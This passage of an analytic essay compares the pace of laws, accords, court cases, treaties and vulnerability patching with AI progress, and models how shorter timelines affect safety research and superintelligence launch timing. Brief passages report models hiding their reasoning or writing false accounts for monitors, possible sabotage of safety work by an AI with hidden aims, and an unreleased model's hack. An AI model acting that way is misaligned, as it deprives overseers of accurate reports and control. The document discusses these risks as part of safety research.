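The postponement went through much more quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's on 29 June, about five weeks before the first of the old deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed most of the changes as cosmetic and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. The EU can evidently change a law in about seven months when a deadline is close, but agreeing on a delay is easier than agreeing on what companies must do.

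One advantage of the slow pace was that the Council and Parliament had time to add a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter, so a law passed within a year would probably have left out the systems that now matter most.

Court cases can take even longer. The US government sued Google over its dominance in internet search in October 2020. The judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025, before any appeals. ChatGPT didn't exist when the case began, but by the end the judge had to consider how AI chatbots might compete with search engines. AI could have helped lawyers get through the documents much faster, but witnesses, hearings and the judge's deliberation would still have taken time.

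Election dates depend least on AI. Americans elected a new House in November 2026 and will not elect another, or a new president, until November 2028. If AI systems that can replace the best human researchers arrive in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, most of the people who will hold office then have already won their elections. Some parliamentary systems are more flexible. In May 2024, the British prime minister called an election for six weeks later.

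Treaties combine the slow parts of all these processes. The United States presented a draft of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1965, and the treaty came into force in March 1970. Forethought doubts that even superintelligent AI would necessarily make creating new treaties or institutions dramatically faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI in place.

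### How much AI progress passes in the meantime

The table converts these durations into AI progress, measured in tenfold increases of effective compute. It assumes that effective compute now grows fiftyfold a year, which is 1.7 tenfold increases a year. Doubling that number gives 3.4.

| Process | Duration | Tenfold increases at the present rate | Tenfold increases at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
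| White House AI accord, from signing to minimum standards | 4 months | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| EU postponement of AI Act rules, from proposal to approval | 7 months | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Late-stage drug trial | 1–4 years | 1.7–6.8 | 3.4–14 |
| Term of the US House of Representatives | 2 years | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to publication | 3.2 years | 5.5 | 11 |
| First AI Act standard, from request to publication | 3.4 years | 5.8 | 12 |
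| US presidential term | 4 years | 6.8 | 14 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from US draft to entry into force | 4.6 years | 7.7 | 15 |
| Google search case, from filing to remedies | 4.9 years | 8.3 | 17 |
| American doctorate | About 5 years | 8.5 | 17 |

Forethought estimates that GPT-4's effective training compute was 100,000 to a million times that of GPT-2, or five to six tenfold increases. At the present rate of growth, effective compute would make another jump of that size in about the time it takes to pass a law like the AI Act. If the rate doubled, it would make two such jumps in that time.

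The higher figures are only a rough guide, because growth is unlikely to continue at these rates for so long. In 2025 Forethought estimated that effective training compute could grow about ten-million-fold over the following decade, or seven tenfold increases. The last column also assumes that the processes don't speed up. If half of the AI Act's passage had kept pace with AI, the figure would be about 8 instead of 11.

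The table could have included several more rows for physical construction. A chip factory takes years to build, and Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews of American projects took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. It expects reviews to be less of an obstacle now because the political climate has changed. Political decisions can thus shorten a calendar-time process without help from AI.

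### Deadlines in the White House accord

The fastest process in the table is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord in which the companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). By 15 October, the task force had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

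The dates for the companies were not set until 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They set January dates for board reviews as well, but promised only to "aim" for these, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

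Four months from signing to standards is very quick for a government initiative, but effective compute grows almost fourfold in that time at the present rate. At twice that rate, it would grow fourteenfold. The deadlines also leave much of the work for later. The first falls a month before the minimum standards are due, and a company can meet it by hiring an auditor who has not yet audited anything.

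Doubling the speed of AI progress wouldn't move either date. Suppose that on 3 December a company was on course to release a new model on 15 February, two weeks after the standards were due. At twice the speed, the model would be ready on 9 January, three weeks before the standards were due.

The effect is much smaller in the running example. With a pass-through of 0.1, finding the idea three months early moves a release forward by nine days. A model due on 5 February would come out on 27 January, just before the deadline. But the shift only gets a release in before the deadline if it was due within nine days after it. For a release equally likely on any day of the year, the chance of that is about 2.5%.

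### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Software security has already had a sudden acceleration of this kind. AI's success rate on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In six months of scanning important open-source programs, the company's models produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff and contractors reviewed only about 6,000. Reviewing the other 23,000 at that rate would take almost two more years.

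After review, a report goes to a program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. A message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing-list archive, quoted Anthropic's figures for May, and the company's disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

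The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, so the maintainers did speed up. But the backlog tripled, because each day about 21 reports arrived and maintainers patched about three flaws. Even with no new reports, clearing it at that pace would take almost four years.

A backlog can cause longer delays than the 1/s limit suggests, because that limit applies to a single task from start to finish, which never gets slower when one step speeds up. When many tasks queue for the same people, a faster first step lengthens the queue. If AI reported flaws twice as fast and maintainers worked at the same pace, the backlog would grow by 39 flaws a day instead of 18, and each new report would wait longer.

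The figures in Anthropic's public ledger are even worse. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

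These counts make the maintainers look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Glasswing* that the dashboard's 629 patches include flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to Anthropic's report, while the figure of 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither figure covers repairs that companies such as Microsoft make quietly to their own software. VulnCheck also sells data on security flaws and advertised its products in the same post.

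Many of the reports need no patch. According to VulnCheck, developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine. Since late October, the developers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only if they are filed publicly, because so many were arriving. Checking a false report still takes a maintainer's time, so the backlog matters even where the software is safe.

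A finding can also lose its value while it waits in the queue, because someone else may find and fix the flaw first. VulnCheck had warned that this becomes more likely the longer a finding waits, and the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Someone else would soon have found these flaws anyway, and finding them early achieved little when nobody had time to act on them.

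More careful checking can help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every flaw and attaches a proof before reporting it. Maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But this shifts much of the work from the maintainers to the checkers. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its rate of disclosure, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy is to pace reports to what maintainers can handle. However, it has sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them.

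### Counting patients instead of days

Some rules can keep pace with AI because they depend on experience instead of dates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

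If ten patients a day use the service, the first stage lasts ten days and the second ends on day 50. With twice as many patients a day, both stages take half as long. The state still collects the same number of cases before it loosens oversight, which a fixed three-month trial could not guarantee. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious problem, the true rate of serious problems is probably below 0.6% (3 ÷ 500, the usual 95% upper limit).

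But a count cannot replace time when a problem develops slowly. The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and many of these take up to twelve weeks to have their full effect. At ten patients a day, the 500th arrives before the first has finished twelve weeks of treatment. To follow n patients for a period d each, when they arrive at a rate a, takes

n ÷ a + d

Faster patient arrivals shorten only the first term, which is 50 days here. Following the last patient for twelve weeks adds 84 days regardless. The fixed share s is therefore 0.63, so faster arrivals could make the observation at most 1.6 times as fast.

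The same limit applies to watching other AI systems after release. A million users in a week can reveal a rare error that appears immediately, but not the effects of relying on a system for a year or how it behaves during a six-month task.

### How institutions might keep up

AI may also speed up the work of governments, but fixed periods for consultation and votes limit the gain. Suppose a law takes three years, divided equally between drafting and analysis, negotiation, and these fixed periods. If AI makes drafting and analysis ten times as fast and negotiation twice as fast, the law takes about 19 months instead of 36. Further speedups in those two parts could never bring the total below a year if the fixed periods stay the same.

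Negotiation might speed up more than this. Forethought suggests that AI delegates could exchange secret information, work out a deal, and then forget everything except the deal itself. This could remove an obstacle, since negotiators often hide what they would accept. But governments would first have to trust the delegates. Forethought observed in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best publicly available AI models. Easing such restrictions early would let governments benefit sooner from any help AI can offer.

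Governments can also act very quickly after a crisis when they have already done the preparatory work. In July 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in eleven days to ban most nuclear tests, and the treaty came into force in October. The crisis sped up the final decision, but formal talks had begun in 1958, so the negotiators already knew most of the technical and political problems.

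Haste can also lead to worse decisions. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course. In its 2026 research note, Forethought expects institutions to respond better when AI progress is slower, because they get more warning and are more likely to have AI systems to help them. It thinks this matters most for dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming.

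A rule that takes effect at a certain level of AI capability, rather than on a set date, avoids part of the problem. Forethought proposes agreeing in advance on a point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as when AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, if each advance is modest, people may struggle to agree that something serious is happening. A rule on emergency measures could take effect at the same point. Lawmakers could do the slow work of writing and passing it beforehand, so that it applies early if AI reaches that point early.

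Any work left until after the trigger still takes time, so the trigger has to come before the danger. If setting up the safeguards takes a time d and effective compute grows at rate g, the right level for the trigger is

dangerous level × e^(−g × d)

If the safeguards take as long as the accord's four months, the trigger should be at 26% of the dangerous level of effective compute, or at 7% if progress is twice as fast as it is now. If they take as long as the AI Act took to pass, the trigger would have to be at about one part in 300,000 of that level. That is far too early to serve as a warning, so a law of that kind has to be in place before the trigger is reached.

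The choice of measure also matters. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is easy to check but doesn't account for better algorithms. With the idea in the running example, a developer could reach the same capability with 6.7 × 10^24 operations and stay below the limit. A trigger based on capability tests would close that gap if evaluators can measure the capability. METR considers its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours, so a trigger set at a week-long task would need a better test than METR's current one.

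## What a shorter timeline costs safety research

Safety research depends on both the calendar and the state of AI. Researchers need months to run experiments and think, but better AI also gives them more realistic systems to study and better tools for the job. A simple model includes both effects:

safety progress = the sum over all remaining months of E × u(C)

E is the research effort in a month, C is the capability of the AI that researchers can work with, and u(C) is how useful their effort is at that capability. The sum ends when AI reaches the danger level, at which an unsolved safety problem could cause a catastrophe.

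Suppose the danger level is two years away and the safety field stays the same size. Its work becomes more useful by the same percentage each month, until a month of work just before the danger level is worth ten times a month today. The two years of work are then worth about 94 of today's months.

### Which months disappear

If a shift puts AI three months ahead today, researchers skip the next three months' worth of capability but spend as long as before at every later level. They lose the three least useful months of the two years, which account for 3.7% of the total value.

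A speedup shortens the time at every level. Bringing the danger level forward by three months requires AI progress to run 14% faster for the whole period. Researchers then lose an eighth of their time at each level, including the last ones before the danger level, and an eighth of their total progress. That loss of progress is more than three times the loss from the shift, although the danger level arrives on the same date in both cases.

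The safety field may also be growing. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI risk, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If the safety field grows 25% a year regardless of AI progress, bringing AI forward by three months makes the field about 5% smaller when AI reaches each level of capability (1.25^−0.25 ≈ 0.95). The table adds this effect to the illustration.

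| How the danger level comes three months early | Safety progress lost, field of constant size | Safety progress lost, field growing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month shift today | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Speedup of 14% for the whole period | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Three-month shift just before the danger level | 28% | 31% |

If the field is growing, nearly two thirds of the loss from a shift today comes from having fewer researchers at every later level of AI capability. That part disappears if people join because AI has become more alarming, since they would also join three months earlier. Safety research would then lose only 2.8%.

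The loss is also smaller if extra researchers add less and less. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled the stock of safety research R with the equation

dR/dt = x^η × R^α + λ × R

Here x is yearly spending and η measures the returns to it. A positive α means that existing research makes further research easier, and a negative λ means that old research goes out of date. Cook guessed that η is 0.3, though he spent as little as five minutes on some of his guesses. At that value, doubling spending produces only 23% more research. If effort works the same way, a field that is 5% smaller produces under 2% less research, and the 8.1% in the table falls to 5%.

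The example idea may not reduce the time available for safety research. In the simplest scenario, its lead disappears long before AI reaches the danger level two years from now, and safety researchers have slightly better AI to work with in the meantime. In the illustration, this benefit equals about two weeks of research at today's usefulness, provided the researchers have access to the improved models. If AI reaches the danger level during the three-month lead, they instead lose up to five weeks of their most useful time.

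### Is later time worth more?

Christiano's argument about overhang, in which a year's advance now brings overall timelines forward by only half a year, implies that safety researchers get the other half-year back later. If a share p of an advance lasts, they lose one unit of time now and regain 1 − p. They break even when later time is worth

1 ÷ (1 − p)

times as much as present time. With p at one half, that is a factor of two, as in his own example. At a pass-through of 0.1, later time has to be worth only 11% more.

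Christiano thought that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. Taken literally, this would make faster progress very good for safety, because researchers would lose one year and regain half a year worth five of today's years. But he said the average difference was smaller than tenfold, and the regained time would not all fall at the end. He thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around GPT-3, but allowed that he might later change his mind about 2023 if good safety work turned out to have begun only when researchers had dangerous systems to study.

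A commenter on Conjecture's post described an extreme case in which an advance would clearly help. Pressing a button completes half of the remaining capabilities research at once, and then all such research stops for as long as that half would have taken. In the two-year illustration, safety researchers would spend a year with AI halfway to the danger level instead of a year getting there, and their total progress would rise by 16%. The gain depends entirely on the halt, since without it the button would just remove a year from the timeline. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related reason people give for welcoming fast progress, that safety work is probably better when researchers do it just before someone builds the risky system. This reason can justify getting close to the danger level only if AI then stays there longer than it otherwise would.

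Temporary slowdowns can have the opposite effect. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that progress might partly catch up after a pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but the critical final period is shorter. If progress makes up six months of a one-year pause, safety research gains twelve months at today's level and loses six nearer the end. By the same break-even rule, the pause helps only if each later month is worth less than twice as much as a month at today's level.

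In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that specific research done then could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. People might work on the wrong risk, or spend years on something that later tools would make easy. He made exceptions for work that sets a better direction, trains people or enlarges the field, and thought an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred later hours.

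Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for earlier work, other things being equal, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will be working on the problem later. With η at 0.3 and a field growing 25% a year, an extra researcher two years from now would add 27% less than one today, before allowing for better AI. This is a good reason for one person to start early, but it is weaker evidence about which months matter most. When AI arrives a month early, the whole field loses a month of work, and the field is larger near the end.

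When Ord was writing, surveyed experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. If AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, that point is already close. Researchers can study powerful systems now, so time regained later is probably not worth ten times as much as time lost today, which weakens Christiano's offset.

Cook and Corlouer also estimated the value of knowing when AGI is near. Giving funders six months' warning, during which they could spend a tenth of their money, raised the model's measure of success by 36%. A year's warning, with a fifth of the money available, raised it by 56%. The warning also made it better to spend more beforehand, so the results do not favour holding back spending until the final months, even though those months are highly valuable in the model.

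### Research that has to happen in sequence

The sum treats a thousand researchers working for a month as equal to one researcher working for a thousand months. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, rejected this assumption in *A note about differential technological development*. In his simplified example, making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

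If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year of slack. Bringing it forward by two years is then fatal, even if researchers finish all of the other 900 person-years of work in exchange. Soares thought most of the work that people defend as helping alignment more than capabilities makes this trade, giving up years on the critical path for more of the research that was never going to be the bottleneck.

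This objection still applies if safety investment rises sharply near the end, as Christiano expects. Soares imagined a capabilities researcher who promises to stop at the brink, when the best minds of the day will join the safety effort. He doubted that much time would remain, since several groups would make the same discoveries and some would convince themselves to go ahead. He thought even five years might not be enough, because some problems need a researcher to withdraw for years and rebuild the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity. Others may need a new generation that has grown up with the flawed ideas of the last.

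When safety research must be done serially, a shift does as much harm as a speedup. Suppose the longest chain of dependent work will take anywhere from zero to 20 years from now, with every length equally likely. Losing three months lowers the chance of finishing in time by 1.25 percentage points, whether those months are lost today or just before AI reaches the danger level. Soares and Christiano therefore disagree partly about whether losing an early month can do little harm.

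One commenter objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide up their work, as they did in wartime. The reply was that nobody yet understood alignment well enough to turn it into an engineering problem. Another commenter suggested that researchers could align one generation of AI well enough for it to help with the next, without needing a complete theory. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's premises for the sake of discussion and asks how researchers could speed up serial work.

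Cook and Corlouer's equation describes a milder version of the problem. With η at 0.3, doing the same research in half the time takes about ten times the yearly spending (2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10), or five times the total. Their 90% interval for η runs from 0.1 to 0.6, so yearly spending would have to rise about a thousandfold at the low end and threefold at the high end. They were also unsure whether accumulated research makes further progress easier or harder, so their interval for α, which represents this effect, runs from −1.5 to 1.

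Soares's argument is strongest when the danger level is decades away. If it is two years away and some essential work takes 25, losing three months makes no difference because the work would not have been finished anyway. The months matter if the work takes only a few years or if AI can shorten it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years. Some long theoretical efforts may therefore no longer need decades. But while a computer can check a proof, researchers have no comparable way to check that they are using the right concepts for alignment.

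### Worlds with short and long timelines

Forethought's 2026 note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI from how well the future goes if people avoid one. Two researchers made separate estimates of the second quantity, as a share of the best achievable future:

| Date of full automation | One researcher's estimate | The other's estimate |
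|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both gave the highest value to 2035, about 30–50% above 2027. They thought extreme concentration of power was more likely on the shortest timeline, and that authoritarian countries would have more influence on the longest. But their estimates for 2027 differed about fivefold, and they said repeating the exercise on another day could easily change the ranking.

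Spread evenly over eight years, the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes to about 1% for every three months. This probably overestimates the effect of a three-month advance, because AI is also harder to improve in worlds with longer timelines, so progress is likely to be slower after automation too. An early idea brings the date forward without changing how hard AI is to improve.

The comparison is more useful for deciding who should prepare for which date. Forethought thinks takeover risk is higher on short timelines, which leaves more of it for researchers to remove. Someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in a 2035 world would have to lower it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 world to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once would plausibly manage that. It is less convinced that funders would, because new projects can't make good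 use of tens of billions of dollars in so little time.

### Does AI speed up safety research first?

A faster schedule does no harm to safety research if AI speeds up both sides equally. Suppose AI makes safety research a times as fast and capabilities progress b times as fast. The amount of safety research at each level of capability then changes by a factor of

a ÷ b

If capabilities progress runs ten times as fast for two years before safety research gets any help, capabilities make what would have been 20 years of progress, while safety research makes two. If safety research gets the help first, researchers might solve important problems before they become urgent.

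One forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on a ten-point scale of how easily AI could speed them up. Capabilities averaged 6.5 and safety 5.2, mainly because capabilities researchers can often measure whether a change worked, while someone working on alignment theory, which scored lowest at 4.0, may not know for years. Companies also have more to gain from automating capabilities research, and an AI with hidden aims might sabotage safety work. The forecaster averaged personal judgements with ratings from chatbots, so the small differences mean little.

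Two areas of safety research ranked above new pretraining algorithms, which scored 5.4 because testing them takes so much compute. Methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI under control scored 5.8, and tests for dangerous abilities scored 5.9. The example idea is a pretraining algorithm, so it belongs to the area of capabilities research that AI was expected to speed up least.

A critic of the forecast pointed out that capabilities researchers will also have to wait longer for feedback. Once an AI can do most week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better can take weeks, whereas many safety experiments can still use short tasks. The delay doesn't apply to ideas that only save compute, since researchers can test those by holding the AI's performance fixed.

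Safety research may also benefit from needing less compute than capabilities research. Under the assumptions used earlier for METR's estimate, researchers had to work almost six times as fast to make overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, because the supply of chips limited progress. If AI also made safety researchers six times as fast, and their work needed few chips, safety could gain ground on capabilities. But if working faster helps only as much as extra spending does in Cook and Corlouer's model, six times the effort would produce about 1.7 times the research (6^0.3), and safety would only keep pace.

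A company could improve the ratio by giving each new model to its safety researchers for a month before using it for capabilities research. In the two-year illustration, AI that is one month more advanced makes safety work 10% more useful.

### Would companies use extra time well?

An extra month is worth little to safety if companies spend it training a stronger model. In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano predicted that 5–50% of AI investment would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. He expected concern about subtle risks to delay AI by three to six months, and by one to two years in a typical case that ended badly. Gabriel Alfour, who argued the more pessimistic side, expected 1–5%. He also doubted that money would buy much progress, because funders struggle to tell which alignment research is good.

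Mills reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that by November 2026 many employees at the leading AI companies doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers had not found a technical way to control these models. Some insiders thought they could find one, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these views are. Neither company dismissed the concern, though. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that harmed its own interests, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security. Several employees still feared that executives would put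 profit first.

If a company waits until a model is safe before releasing it, an early idea may not reduce the time available for safety work. Suppose the safety work needs ten more months and training will finish in eight. The company holds the model for two months. If an early idea lets training finish in five, the company holds it for five months and releases it on the same date. The idea does reduce the time for safety work if a rival's launch or pressure from investors determines the release date.

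Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that holding back a release does not remove the risk of using the model inside the company. According to Mills, unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A company that withholds its best model and uses it to build the next one gives the public more time before release, but does not delay when its own systems reach the danger level.

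A shorter timeline can also make outside safety research less useful. If outsiders can work only with models six months behind the internal frontier, each month of their research in the two-year illustration is worth 44% less. Staff with full access don't have that problem, but they may not be able to trust what they see. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for human monitors. If this gets worse as models improve, safety research could start to become less useful before AI reaches the danger level, and the last months might not be the most valuable.

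## Weighing earlier benefits against added risk

People benefit from having advanced AI sooner, and losing months of safety work matters only if those months would have made a catastrophe less likely. Most models of this trade-off are designed to find the best time to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They can also be used to tell whether a small change in the date helps or harms, because launching earlier does harm as long as waiting is still worthwhile.

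### When to stop waiting

The simplest rule comes from a 2021 model by Binder, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises. In the model, until somebody launches an aligned superintelligence, humanity faces a risk of extinction from other causes at a rate h per year. A successful launch ends that risk, but the launch has a probability q of killing everyone. Safety research lowers q over time.

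The chance that humanity survives until a launch at time t, and then survives the launch, is e^(−ht) × (1 − q). Waiting raises this chance as long as

growth rate of (1 − q) > h

In words, keep waiting while the launch gets safer proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. If q falls at a steady rate k, the best moment to launch is when

q = h ÷ (h + k)

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. A launch risk that starts at 20% takes 30 years to fall that far. A government that cared only about its own survival, and thought it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch when the launch risk had fallen to 9%.

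### Bostrom's case for people alive today

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential. In his 2026 paper, he takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

His first model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

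(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Even if medicine added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

These figures are so high because the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after it (1 ÷ 1,400). Setting the derivative of life expectancy to zero shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

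(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with an individual's risk of dying in place of humanity's risk of extinction. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, this substitution shortens the best wait from about 30 years to eight months, so people launch when the risk is still 19%.

The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

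| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little, and also when it improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. The longest waits come from high initial risk combined with slow but real progress. (One entry in the full table is wrong. A commenter recalculated the wait for a 95% risk that falls 1% a year as 31.4 years instead of 14.3, and the formula confirms this.)

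Bostrom then adds features of people's preferences one at a time. For a risk that falls 10% a year, they change the best delay as follows:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
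| The same, and extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait in the second row because it reduces the value of living for centuries. If life after the launch is much better than life today, discounting shortens the wait, since people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

The constant death rate is a simplification that matters more than any of these. A rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but it greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk falls to 6%, and the eight-month delay in the basic model becomes about 11 years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive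 would die at a higher rate as they aged, but it would still be years rather than months.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The rate of safety progress will probably vary over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress before anyone has AGI, then rapid progress once researchers can study the actual system and use its help, and then diminishing returns. He therefore separates the time until developers have AGI from the pause between having it and deploying it widely.

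In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, at 25% for the next year, and more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months. Bostrom's motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth" describes the best plan if people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, which is to skip the five years entirely and pause for 1.3 years.

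At these rates, the fast route leads to a launch with a 10.5% risk, and the slow route leads to a launch four and a half years later with a 9.4% risk. The fast route looks good mainly because of the pause, which lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 10.5%. The advice to hurry also depends on the starting risk. If that is 80% or above in this scenario, being able to speed up the first phase doesn't make the best launch date any earlier.

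An early efficiency idea can shorten the time to AGI, but it doesn't make anyone pause. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading company uses up its own lead, because that needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He notes that present leads are a few months at most. A company that kept the example idea secret would add about five weeks to its lead and could use them for safety work. If it published the idea, its rivals would also move forward by about five weeks, so its lead wouldn't grow.

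Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might impose it too early, so people lose patience before it is needed. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Better algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. For these reasons, he does not think his models support any particular policy by themselves.

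Fixing a launch date also makes poor use of new information. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and test it each time safety work has lowered the risk by a further fifth. A system with a risk of 30% fails a test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing delays the average launch by almost two years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing brings the launch forward, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

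### Objections to counting only existing people

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, but finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom say he merely worked out what one ethical view implies, while readers come away with the message that AI companies should hurry. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and to postpone the one that includes future generations.

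Haggstrom also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody builds superintelligence. This objection is about who has the right to take the risk, so changing the numbers in a model can't answer it.

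Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but in his analysis a planner decides for the patient. People want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and a count of healthy life-years leaves much of that out.

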